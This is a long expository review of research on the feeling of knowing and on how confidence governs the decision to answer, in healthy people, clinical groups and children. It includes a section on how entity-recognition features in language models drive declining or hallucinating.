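They also had to explain why people would judge whether they know an answer before trying to retrieve it, since the judgment saves no effort if it is as hard as retrieval. In their computer model, the judgment depends only on how active the memory of the problem is, so it doesn't require the slow and uncertain step of following the link from the problem to its answer.

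The brain recordings are consistent with this. Trials with accurate retrieval differed from calculation trials as early as 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, before the 400 to 800 milliseconds when signs of recollection usually appear.

Reder uses "feeling of knowing" for a judgment made before any search of memory, and Hart uses it for one made after a search has failed. Paynter and colleagues admit that this difference may have caused confusion. But familiarity affects the later judgment as well. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) had people learn pairs of words and later recall the second word when shown the first. Before learning the pairs, people rated the pleasantness of half of the first words, which made those words more familiar. This raised the feeling of knowing for those pairs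 but did not improve recall. Recall improved when people produced the second word themselves while learning instead of reading it, but the feeling of knowing did not increase. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the feeling comes from detecting the stored answer. However, in another experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, exposure to either the question's terms or the answer raised the feeling.

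### What comes to mind, right or wrong

A person who searches her memory for a name and fails to recall it may still come up with its first letter, its length or a few similar names. According to Koriat, she cannot check directly whether these fragments are right, so she bases her feeling of knowing on how many there are and how easily they come to mind.

Koriat tested this on 30 students at the University of Haifa. In each of 40 trials, a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, appeared for one second. The students then named the colours of printed words for 18 seconds, to keep them from rehearsing. Next they reported as many of the letters as they could, earning a point for each right letter but nothing on that trial if any letter was wrong. Whatever they had recalled, they then rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100. Finally, they tried to pick it out from eight options.

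| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Feeling-of-knowing ratings rose with the number of letters a student reported, and they were a useful guide to later recognition, with a gamma correlation of 0.55. But the number of letters alone predicted recognition about as well, with a gamma of 0.58.

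Wrong letters usually take the place of right ones, so Koriat compared trials with the same number of right letters. In 19 of 20 comparisons, students who reported more wrong letters had a stronger feeling of knowing, but their recognition was worse in 15 of 19. On two trials, a student reported four wrong letters, and the average feeling-of-knowing rating was 90. Both times, the student had recalled the string from the previous trial.

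So errors produce the feeling of knowing, as knowledge does. The feeling is still usually accurate because most of what people retrieve is right. In the experiment, 88.8% of all the letters they retrieved were correct. Koriat concludes that the accuracy of the feeling reveals more about memory than about people's ability to monitor it. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) extended the argument to general knowledge. On deceptive questions, which bring more wrong information to mind than right, people who could recall no answer had a strong feeling of knowing, and those with a stronger feeling were worse at recognizing the answer.

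People may have some sense of whether the fragments they recall are correct. Koriat himself expected correct fragments to come to mind more easily, and ease strengthens the feeling of knowing. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, note that studies disagree on whether the accuracy of fragments affects the feeling.

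Some evidence still supports direct access. In the eye-tracking study *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, people saw a scene, rated their feeling of knowing, and then looked for the face that belonged with the scene. Those with a stronger feeling looked at the correct face sooner. The paper interprets this as an indirect sign of access to the stored face. But Koriat's account predicts the same result, because someone who already had a vague image of the face in mind would also look at it sooner.

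### How familiarity and retrieval combine

Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, proposed that both accounts are right but apply at different times. The question's familiarity acts first and determines whether a person searches her memory. If she does, what she finds adds to the feeling of knowing.

The idea came from questions that mislead people. When Israelis were asked which US state Yale University is in, nobody gave the right answer, and 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% recognised it. Another group was asked the same about the College of William and Mary. None of them offered an answer, and their feeling of knowing was suitably weak. Both questions have the same fifty possible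 answers, but "Yale" was familiar, so people started going through the states.

To test the proposal, they wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, then asked the same about *The Legend of Joseph*, an obscure ballet. People can list many more composers than choreographers, so more candidates should come to mind for the music. Koriat's account predicts that more candidates produce a stronger feeling of knowing, even though they should logically make a person less sure of picking the right one.

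Forty students answered or skipped 72 such questions and rated their chance of recognising the answer among four options. They offered an answer only 12% of the time, and three quarters of those answers were wrong. Ratings averaged 49% for questions about familiar things and 33% for questions about unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45% when many candidates were available and 38% when few were. The number of candidates clearly affected ratings for familiar questions but only weakly for unfamiliar ones, as expected from the proposal.

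The questions with more candidates were also slightly easier, but this probably doesn't explain their higher ratings. The difference in difficulty was, if anything, larger for the unfamiliar questions, where the ratings hardly changed. In a further experiment, the pattern appeared when students delayed their ratings but not when they gave them immediately, which supports the suggested order of events.

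A false feeling of familiarity also affects what people do. Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite experiments in which making people more familiar with questions they could not answer made them slower to say "don't know" and more likely to claim to know. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, found that even familiar surroundings strengthened the feeling of knowing and made people keep up unsuccessful searches for longer. Long searches might themselves make people feel that they know something, but that can't explain how familiarity affects decisions made in under a second.

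### Familiar names in language models

Some language models contain a similar signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the Gemma models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

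They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into many simpler features. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and on unknown names. A few features in the middle layers separated the two groups across all four types of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on invented or misspelt names such as "Wilson Brown", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan".

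To test whether these features affect the decision to decline, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model, it declined almost every question. When they altered the model to stop it producing this feature, it declined far less often than before. They also strengthened random features as a comparison. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

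Strengthening the known-name feature had only a slight effect on how often the model declined. The rate could have fallen further, because removing the unknown-name feature lowered it considerably. So in Gemma, the evidence that unfamiliar names make the model decline is stronger than the evidence that familiar names stop it from declining. The changes were also about twice as large as the model's total normal activation at that point, so they are better evidence of what the features can do when altered strongly than of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

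Ferrando and colleagues first found the features in a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained. Post-training, when developers train a model to decline questions, apparently made use of a signal the model already had. The unknown-name feature also weakens the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the answer. This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's proposal that people hardly search their memory when a question is unfamiliar.

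*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress these, and the model answers. With a made-up name such as Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses them and the model declines.

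The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Much as with the question about Yale, the name was familiar and a plausible answer was available, but neither was evidence that the answer was right.

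Ferrando and colleagues' definition of a known name shows why such errors are likely. They count a player as "known" if the model gives two right answers about him, such as his birthplace and team, even if it can't give his height. A feature that separates known names from unknown ones may therefore not separate known facts from unknown ones about the same person.

A person's early feeling of knowing usually starts a search, and if the search finds nothing, she can still say "I don't know". A false feeling then wastes some of her time. In a model that answers straight away, however, the familiar-name signal can change the decision from declining to answering, and there is no later search whose failure could stop the answer.

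### Telling a false signal from an ignored one

In the Karpathy example, as Anthropic's researchers explain it, the decision follows a wrong signal, so the failure is in monitoring. Ferrando and colleagues deliberately produced a similar error in Gemma. The model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when they made the signal false by strengthening the known-name feature.

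A confident wrong answer about a famous person could also come from a control failure. To tell this from a monitoring failure, a tester needs a separate measure of the signal and a comparison between facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, with equally familiar names in both groups. The tester could first make the model answer every question to find out which facts it knows, then repeat the questions with the option to decline and record the signal just before each answer. The table shows invented results for two models.

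| Questions | Model A: average signal | Model A: answered | Model B: average signal | Model B: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous name, fact known | 0.90 | 95% | 0.90 | 95% |
| Famous name, fact not known | 0.88 | 94% | 0.30 | 90% |
| Obscure name, fact not known | 0.10 | 8% | 0.10 | 88% |

Both models give many wrong answers about famous people. Model A's monitoring has failed, because its signal is almost the same whether or not it can answer correctly, and it answers or declines according to that signal. Model B's signal drops when it can't answer correctly, but it answers nearly every question anyway, so its control has failed. Model A declines questions about obscure names, where its signal is low. Without those questions, a tester could not rule out that its control has failed too.

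Ferrando and colleagues found their features using a score that compares known names with unknown ones, which corresponds to comparing the top and bottom rows. For this diagnosis, the important comparison is between the first two rows. The tester can measure it by computing an AUROC for right and wrong answers about famous names alone. A value near 0.5 would mean that the signal separates those answers no better than chance, however well it separates famous names from obscure ones.

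The result also depends on which signal the tester measures. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports the model's next-word probabilities for two unfinished sentences about the sport a person plays. For Michael Jordan, the top prediction was "basketball" at 72.8%. For Michael Batkin, it was "golf" at 12.1%. Output probabilities can thus reflect uncertainty about an unfamiliar name. If they were also low when the name was famous but the model lacked the requested fact, they would indicate an error even while the familiar-name feature stayed high.

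The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Model B would improve if its developers trained it to decline to answer whenever its signal is below 0.5, but model A needs a signal that responds to the particular fact.

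## Groups in whom confidence and the decision to answer separate

Model B in the last example had a signal that dropped when it could not answer correctly, but it answered anyway. Healthy students rarely do this when money depends on their answers. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, students' decisions about whether to answer followed their confidence very closely, even when that confidence was misplaced. Other researchers have looked for a weaker link between confidence and decisions in psychiatric patients, children, older people with memory problems and autistic people.

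To identify a person whose decisions to answer don't follow their confidence, a researcher needs to measure that person's forced-report accuracy, resolution, control sensitivity and criterion. Without all four, the researcher can easily mistake one kind of failure for another.

### Schizophrenia

Danion (2001), in *Defective relationship between subjective experience and behavior in schizophrenia*, compared 18 patients with schizophrenia to 18 people without it. Both groups took a general-knowledge test under two incentive conditions. The patients had worse monitoring, meaning they were less able to judge which of their answers were right. They also had lower control sensitivity, meaning their decisions to answer depended less on their own sense of being right. But the change in incentives affected their criterion for answering about as much as the comparison group's.

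The patients apparently noticed when the incentives changed and adjusted how cautious they were, but they had difficulty choosing which answers to hold back. Their choices fell somewhere between those of the two people in the earlier example, one of whom gave the five answers she was most confident in while the other picked five at random. The evidence that they responded normally to incentives is not very strong, because a comparison of two groups of 18 can easily miss a moderate difference.

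Koren, Poyurovsky and colleagues (2005), in *The Neuropsychological Basis of Competence to Consent in First-Episode Schizophrenia*, asked whether such problems affect a patient's ability to consent to treatment. They describe two imaginary patients who each understand one benefit and one risk of a drug but misunderstand another benefit and another risk. One realises this and asks for an explanation before deciding. The other accepts the treatment straight away, either because he doesn't know he has misunderstood or because he knows but doesn't care. A test of understanding alone would give both patients the same score.

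The study tested 21 patients in hospital in Israel with a first episode of schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. They took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people match cards by colour, shape or number and have to work out the rule, which changes during the test, from being told "right" or "wrong". Before hearing whether each of the 64 sorts was right, the patients rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and said whether they wanted the sort to count. A sort that counted earned ten cents if right and lost ten cents if wrong, so the best criterion was 50%.

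Patients whose decisions followed their confidence more closely also better understood the proposed treatment (correlation 0.60) and its risks (0.47). The share of sorts they got right correlated only about 0.2 with either. Together, six measures of monitoring and control explained 64% of the differences in understanding, while five ordinary scores from the card test explained 25%. Both percentages are inflated because the study had only 21 patients. In a sample that small, six measures unrelated to understanding would explain about 30% on average and five would explain about 25%, so the ordinary scores did no better than chance. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients' control was worse than other people's.

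Two patients did badly in the interview about consent, and their decisions about which sorts to count seemed unrelated to their confidence, or even opposed to it. They left out sorts they were sure of and counted sorts they doubted. Koren and colleagues report this as a qualitative observation and do not base an analysis on it, but it is the most extreme separation of confidence and decision in any of these groups.

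### Careless ratings and shifted criteria

Control sensitivity is a correlation between decisions and confidence ratings, and a rating is only a rough measure of how sure a person feels. If her ratings reflect her confidence poorly, the correlation drops even when she always acts on that confidence.

Suppose a woman has four candidate answers that feel 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% likely to be right, and only the last two are right. She gives every answer that feels more than 60% likely, which means the last two. If her ratings match her feelings, her confidence has a gamma correlation of 1 with both correctness and the decision to answer. Now suppose she uses the scale carelessly and writes 20%, 65%, 55% and 90%. There are four ways to pair an answer she gave with one she withheld, and in one of these pairs the withheld answer now has the higher rating. Both gammas fall to 0.5, although she gave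 the same answers for the same reasons.

The patients with schizophrenia in Danion's study had both low resolution and low control sensitivity. Two real impairments would produce this result, but so would a difference in care, if the patients used the rating scale less carefully than the comparison group. Schizophrenia can impair attention, and a patient who loses track of the scale will appear to ignore her doubts even if she acts on them.

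Careless confidence ratings can be distinguished from a real problem with monitoring or control by measuring how much accuracy a person gains when she is free to skip questions. Careless ratings don't affect which answers she gives, so she should gain as much as anybody else. She should gain less if her decisions to answer don't depend on her confidence, or if her confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Koren and colleagues calculated this gain by subtracting the share of all sorts that were right from the share of counted sorts that were right. It correlated 0.57 with how well patients understood the risks of treatment. Careless ratings can't explain this correlation, because the gain is calculated without them, but a smaller gain could reflect either weak control or weak monitoring.

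The negative correlations in the two unusual patients are harder to attribute to noisy ratings, because noise pushes a correlation towards zero and turns a positive one negative only by chance. Misunderstanding the scale is also unlikely, because every patient had first used it to rate the confidence of five fictional characters, such as Mary, who was "absolutely sure" of her mother's name. The two patients may still have misunderstood what it meant to count a sort, which that exercise did not cover. They may also have had little interest in the money, but Koren and colleagues did not measure motivation.

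A shifted criterion can also be mistaken for a broken link between confidence and the decision to answer. If the person with ten perfectly calibrated candidate answers lowers her criterion from 0.50 to 0.20, she gives eight answers instead of five, and her accuracy falls from 75% to 60%. Her control sensitivity is perfect in both cases. She seems to be ignoring her doubts only because she has become more willing to take risks.

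A lower criterion for answering could explain why marijuana increased wrong answers but not right ones, because most low-confidence answers in a recall test are wrong. But the drug could also have made wrong answers feel more convincing. Choosing between these explanations requires confidence ratings as well as counts of wrong answers.

It is harder to classify people whose criterion for answering wavers. Somebody who demands 40% confidence for one question and 80% for the next will give some answers that she trusts less than others she withholds, and her control sensitivity will fall. It seems reasonable to count this as a weakened link between confidence and the decision to answer, since her confidence no longer determines whether she answers. But she would need a steadier standard, and telling her to pay more attention to her doubts might not help.

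### Children

The evidence is mixed on whether children learn to recognise their errors some years before they learn to act on them. Such a delay would clearly show confidence separating from the decision to answer. *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills* (Bayard, van Loon and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which older schoolchildren based their decisions on their judgments more systematically than younger ones. It also cites studies in which preschoolers already asked for help when uncertain, so some control appears very early.

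Their own study tested 305 Swiss children, 140 in second grade and 165 in fourth grade, and most of them again a year later. The children learned the meanings of Japanese characters, rated how sure they were that they would later pick the right picture for each one, and chose which characters to study again. They then took a test with four pictures per question. They had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer on a seven-point scale. Finally, they reviewed their answers and chose whether to keep or withdraw each one. A right answer they kept earned one point, a wrong answer they kept lost three, and a withdrawn answer earned nothing.

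| Group | Right answers, forced report | Right answers kept | Wrong answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 45.1% | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| The same children a year later | 62.1% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Fourth graders | 54.8% | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| The same children a year later | 68.2% | 71.2% | 78.2% |

At first, the second graders kept 63% of their right answers and 48% of their wrong ones, so only about half of the answers they kept were right. With these penalties, an answer is worth keeping only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The averages imply a loss of about half a point per question, so the children would have done better to withdraw every answer. A year later, about 80% of the answers they kept were right, and they would have gained slightly.

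The children's decisions followed their confidence to some extent. Averaged over both years, the gamma correlation between confidence and keeping an answer was 0.60 for the younger group and 0.74 for the older one. Koriat and Goldsmith's students averaged 0.93 on their multiple-choice test. The link may therefore be weaker in children, and it seems to strengthen with age.

Monitoring was probably the larger problem. In the second year, the children's average confidence was 5.3 out of 7 for right answers and 4.5 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.8. It was 5.6 for answers they kept and 4.2 for answers they withdrew, a gap of 1.3. Their confidence was therefore more closely related to whether they kept an answer than to whether it was right. Their choices about what to study again followed the same pattern. Bayard and colleagues conclude that the children's control stayed poor mainly because they were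 too optimistic. But a low criterion for keeping answers would also make children keep too many wrong ones, and the seven-point confidence scale can't show what chance of being right a child thinks she has.

Careless ratings are possible here too, as younger children may use the thermometer less consistently. Children who were confident about some answers tended to be confident about others, but this shows only that some children are generally more confident, not that a child's rating of a particular answer is precise. The children also rated each answer immediately but decided whether to keep it only after finishing the test. If a child's confidence changed in between, her decision could follow her new confidence exactly and still not match the old rating.

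The best evidence that control can improve separately from confidence comes from a second group of 144 children, who were as old as the first group in its second year but had never taken the test. Comparing the two groups suggests that confidence ratings after the test became more accurate mainly because the children got older. Decisions to keep or withdraw answers seem to have improved because the children knew the task. For example, third graders who had taken the test before kept 71% of their right answers, while third graders new to it kept 65%. If these decisions depended on confidence alone, practice should not improve them without also making confidence more accurate.

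### Mild cognitive impairment

Even healthy older adults tend to overestimate their performance on memory tests, according to the studies that Bampa, Tsolaki and colleagues (2023) review in *Metacognitive Differences in Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Healthy Cognition*. Their monitoring is often worse than younger people's when they recall or recognise something they recently learned, but often just as good for general knowledge. These age differences tend to shrink or disappear once researchers account for test performance. Studies of control have also had mixed results, with some finding that older people divide their study time less well and others that they concentrate sensibly on whatever is worth most.

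Bampa and colleagues tested 50 people with amnestic mild cognitive impairment and 50 healthy people, with an average age of 62. People with this impairment have a noticeable decline in memory but can still live independently, and it is often an early stage of Alzheimer's disease. These patients also had problems in at least one other area of thinking. Both groups took the card-sorting test and several memory tests. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and then said whether they wanted the answer included in their score. An included answer gained a point if it was right and lost a point if it was wrong, while an answer they left out didn't affect the score.

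On every test, the patients got fewer answers right than the healthy group and were less confident. But they chose to count more wrong answers toward their scores. They seem similar to the second imaginary patient in the study of consent, who knows he doesn't understand but goes ahead anyway.

The measures can't establish that. People who get more answers wrong have more wrong answers to include. If a healthy person gets ten answers wrong, a patient gets twenty wrong and each includes 30% of them, the patient includes six wrong answers and the healthy person three, although their decisions are equally good. Another measure was the share of answers that were either wrong but included or right but left out. It also rises with the number of errors, and for someone who includes every answer, it equals the error rate.

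The evidence that the patients were overconfident has a similar problem. Bampa and colleagues divided each person's average confidence rating by the share of answers they got right, and counted any result above 4 as overconfidence. A person who rates every answer "not at all certain" and gets 20% right therefore scores 1/0.2, or 5, and counts as overconfident. On the card test, the healthy group averaged 4.66 and the patients 4.79, and the difference was not significant.

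Some patients may well include answers they doubt. Testing this would require calculating the correlation between confidence ratings and yes-or-no decisions for each person. Bampa and colleagues asked both of the necessary questions, but they compared group averages instead. Their results are compatible with a weak link between confidence and decisions, a low criterion for including answers, poor monitoring, or any combination of these.

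A later trial suggests that training can improve these patients' decisions. In *The Efficacy of a Metacognitive Training Program in Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Bampa, Moraitou and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 45 patients to ten weekly sessions of either metacognitive training or ordinary cognitive exercises. Six months later, the metacognitive training group still had better metacognitive control. But these patients had also improved in cognitive flexibility and immediate recall of pictures, so they may have included fewer errors simply because they made fewer.

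### Autistic people and the setting of the test

Research on autistic people offers a better-controlled comparison, because the autistic and non-autistic groups sometimes have equally good memory and monitoring. Maras, Norris and Brewer (2020), in *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism*, showed 30 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults a 36-second film of a bank robbery and asked them 20 questions about it. They could not withhold answers, but they could choose how precise to be, for example by saying that a robber's clothes were "dark" instead of "navy blue". In the last part of the test, they were told to put accuracy first and give the precise answer only if they were certain. Half of the participants answered an experimenter in person and half answered online.

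The autistic and non-autistic participants did not differ in accuracy or in how well their confidence tracked it. The autistic participants chose the level of detail less well than the others when an experimenter asked the questions, but just as well when they answered online. So the same kind of person may control their answers well in one setting and badly in another. Talking to a stranger could use up attention needed for the decision. It could also change people's aims, since non-autistic people may take more care to avoid embarrassing themselves in front of an experimenter. The groups would then differ in their criterion for answering. Each combination of group and setting had only about 15 people.

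Maras and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. Grainger and colleagues let autistic children remove answers from a general-knowledge test. These children's confidence differed less than other children's between right and wrong answers, and between answers they kept and answers they removed. Danion's patients showed the same two deficits, and careless ratings could explain the results in both studies. Sawyer and colleagues found no overall difference between autistic and other adults. But on a test of recognising emotions in faces, 40% of the autistic adults withheld no answers, compared with 13.5% of the others. Most of those who withheld none had poor monitoring.

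In a study by Cherkaoui and Gilbert, autistic people correctly predicted that they would do worse at remembering to carry out tasks later, but did not set themselves more reminders to compensate. Their predictions were accurate, so careless ratings are not a good explanation. Koriat and Helstrup's point about goals still applies, because setting a reminder takes effort and someone may decide that the task isn't worth it.

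### Different brain areas for sensing doubt and revising

If monitoring and control depend on different parts of the brain, an illness or a drug could impair one and spare the other. Qiu, Su and colleagues (2018), in *The neural system of metacognition accompanying decision-making in the prefrontal cortex*, looked for such parts by scanning 21 people while they made each decision twice. In one task they filled in a square of a Sudoku puzzle, and in the other they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They saw the puzzle or the dots for two seconds, chose one of four answers and rated their confidence. Then they saw the same puzzle or dots for four seconds, and chose and rated again. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that about half the first answers were correct.

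Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, rose with people's uncertainty about their first answer, even when that answer was right, so the area was not just responding to errors. The activity fell as the second look made people more certain. Activity in the lateral frontopolar cortex, near the front tip of the brain, was related instead to how much people benefited from the second look.

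The table gives correlations across the 21 people. "Sensitivity" is how well a person's uncertainty separated their wrong answers from their right ones, and "gain" is how much their accuracy improved with the second decision. The correlations with sensitivity are for how strongly activity in each area rose with uncertainty, and those with gain are for the area's average activity.

| Area | Sensitivity, Sudoku | Sensitivity, dots | Gain, Sudoku | Gain, dots |
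|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsal anterior cingulate | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Lateral frontopolar | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.69 | −0.39 |

People with more activity in the frontopolar area gained more on Sudoku but less on the dots task, which makes the area an odd candidate for a general control centre. The negative correlation is weak and passes the usual significance threshold only in a one-tailed test, which assumes the correlation's direction in advance.

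The two abilities also separated in people's behaviour. People who were good at sensing their errors in Sudoku were usually good at it with the dots, but how much they gained from deciding again in one task was almost unrelated to how much they gained in the other. Qiu and colleagues measured this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 for perfectly consistent scores and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Alpha was 0.85 for sensing errors and 0.03 for the gain from deciding again.

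The gains on the two tasks seem to depend on different things, since noise is not a plausible explanation for the low correlation between them. An unreliable measure of gain could lower the correlation, just as careless ratings can lower control sensitivity, but the gain was consistent from session to session within each task, with an alpha of 0.80 for Sudoku and 0.76 for the dots. If the same ability had produced the gain in both tasks, measures this reliable could have correlated at up to about 0.78.

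It is less clear whether those things are forms of control. Everybody had to decide twice on every trial, so the gain measures how much a longer look helped, not whether people chose to reconsider doubtful answers and leave the others alone. With the dots, a second look provides new evidence, while in Sudoku it gives people more time to reason about the same grid. Somebody who is quick at logic but has ordinary eyesight would gain different amounts on the two tasks even if she used her doubts in the same way on both. The study is good evidence that sensing errors is a general ability, but weaker evidence that acting on doubt is a separate one. It does not directly test whether people say "I don't know" when they should.

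### Weak link, shifted criterion or poor monitoring

No group clearly shows low control sensitivity with normal resolution, the pattern expected if only the link between confidence and the decision to answer were weak. The table shows how well each explanation fits the evidence.

| Finding | Weak link | Shifted criterion | Poor monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, general knowledge | Likely, if the ratings were careful enough | Unlikely, as incentives had a normal effect | Likely, with the same condition |
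| Two patients who counted the sorts they doubted | Likely, if they understood the choice | Cannot explain the reversal | Cannot explain the reversal |
| Schoolchildren who kept wrong answers | Contributes, mostly in younger children | Possible | Probably the main cause |
| Mild cognitive impairment | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Autistic adults questioned in person | Possible | Possible | Unlikely, as monitoring matched the other group's |

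The table omits the Sudoku and dots experiment because its participants could not withhold an answer. Among the findings in the table, only the two patients in the card-sorting study show a separation that would be hard to explain by noisy ratings or a different criterion. The case that schizophrenia as a whole weakens the link between confidence and the decision to answer would be much stronger if patients rated the same answers twice. The agreement between their two ratings would show how much of the drop in control sensitivity comes from noise in the ratings.

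## When healthy people answer although they are unsure

Healthy people also give answers they doubt, even when they are free to say "I don't know". Declining to answer can disappoint the person who asked and waste the effort already spent on the question.

### "6:20" or "early evening"

A person who is unsure can give a vaguer answer instead of declining to answer. Goldsmith and Koriat use the example of a witness asked when an incident happened. "6:20" would be a guess. "Between 6:15 and 6:30" is probably right, "between 6 and 7" is very likely right, and "early evening" is certainly right but may not help the court.

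Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, proposed that people give the most precise answer that passes their response criterion. In their experiments, people answered each question with both a narrow and a wide range, such as a three-year and a ten-year range for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title. They then chose which answer to give, and in two of the experiments they did so as if they were expert witnesses. They chose the narrow one about 55% of the time, and a threshold on their confidence in it predicted about 90% of their choices. But Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, point out that these people had only two levels of precision to choose from.

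When people can choose any range, the rule leads to odd answers. Someone who has no idea when Disney released *Snow White* might have to say "between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure, but few people would give that answer. When Yaniv and Foster asked people in 1997 for ranges wide enough to be right 95% of the time, only 47% of the ranges contained the true value. The ranges would have had to be 17 times wider to reach 95%. Overconfidence probably explains part of the shortfall, but Yaniv and Foster suspected that people also avoid ranges that would sound ridiculous in conversation.

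Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added a second criterion, a minimum level of informativeness. This minimum depends on the question and on who is asking. Israeli judges accepted "1920–1950" as an answer to when Franklin Roosevelt was first elected president. But they found "1900–1930" too vague for when David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, moved to the country, a date every Israeli pupil learns. A person who knows too little can't satisfy both criteria, because any answer she is sure enough of is too vague to be useful.

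### Answers below a person's own criterion

To see what people do in this conflict, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave 24 students at the University of Haifa 40 questions with numerical answers, half of them hard and half easier. The students first answered as precisely or as vaguely as they liked, aiming to be as helpful as possible to a friend, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then had to answer the same questions with a range that was only just informative, and got 25% of the hard questions and 70% of the easier ones right. They could not answer "don't know", but another 24 students in a later experiment could.

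| Measure | Hard, must answer | Easier, must answer | Hard, may say "don't know" | Easier, may say "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" responses | – | – | 45% | 30% |
| Average confidence in answers given | 60% | 71% | 69% | 79% |
| Answers given that were right | 37% | 63% | 39% | 65% |
| Answers below the person's own criterion | 45% | 27% | 20% | 15% |

The students who had to answer could make an answer vaguer to be surer of it. They did this when they were unsure, but not enough to be equally sure of every answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated each student's criterion as the confidence level below which answers were rare and above which they suddenly became common. The criterion averaged 69%, and 45% of the answers to hard questions fell below it. A second way of estimating the criterion put a higher share of answers below it, but the difference between hard and easier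 questions was the same.

In a further experiment, students who did not rate their confidence gave equally precise answers, so the students in the first group were not just using a low rating as a warning to go with a risky answer, as when somebody says "1937, but I'm not sure". Ackerman and Goldsmith also ran an experiment with only hard questions, to rule out the possibility that something other than difficulty set the hard questions apart from the easier ones. They let students read the answers to half of the questions beforehand, in short texts on the same topics. Confidence fell below the criterion for 25% of the students' answers to these questions and 45% of their answers to the rest.

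The estimate assumes that each student has one criterion for all questions, so these students may not have broken their own rule. A student who thinks that a friend expects less certainty about an obscure fact may lower her criterion for it, and her decisions would then still follow her confidence. The experiments do show that people knowingly give doubtful answers when they could have given safer, vaguer ones. One likely reason is that a uselessly vague answer disappoints the listener at once, while a wrong one may come to light much later or never.

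Letting students say "don't know" relieved much of the conflict. However, Ackerman and Goldsmith describe the lower rates as shares of the questions. If that total includes questions students declined to answer, the rates among the answers they gave would be about 36% and 21%, a smaller improvement. The two researchers think some students kept giving doubtful answers because it is embarrassing to admit ignorance too often.

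Being able to withhold answers also improved accuracy very little. Students with this option withheld answers to nearly half of the hard questions, but 61% of the hard answers they gave were wrong, compared with 63% for students who had to answer. Students with the option had mostly stopped giving answers they doubted, but many of the answers they trusted were wrong too. Their average confidence in the hard answers they gave was 69%.

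### Settling for less after a long effort

People also give doubtful answers when they have worked on a problem for a long time. In most tasks, they are less confident in slow answers than in quick ones. A simple theory of effort, in which people think until they are confident enough, predicts equal confidence in both. Rakefet Ackerman proposed in *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014) that people start with a high criterion for confidence and lower it as they work. A student might give an answer in the first ten seconds only if she is 80% sure of it, but accept 40% after a minute. She also has a time limit, after which she stops no matter how confident she is.

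In *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, Ackerman (2013) tested this idea by giving 44 students word puzzles. For one puzzle, they had to find a word that combines with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). The students rated their confidence three seconds after seeing a puzzle and then every 15 seconds until they answered. Half of them had a "don't know" button.

Students' confidence rose as they worked on a puzzle, but the longer they took, the less confident they were in their final answer. In one of the two groups, the first confidence rating averaged 33% on puzzles that students went on to solve fairly quickly, and they kept working after giving it. On the slowest quarter of the puzzles, their confidence in their final answers also averaged 33%. The "don't know" button did not change the pattern. Students pressed it after 57 seconds on average, but they still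 answered other puzzles slowly and with little confidence.

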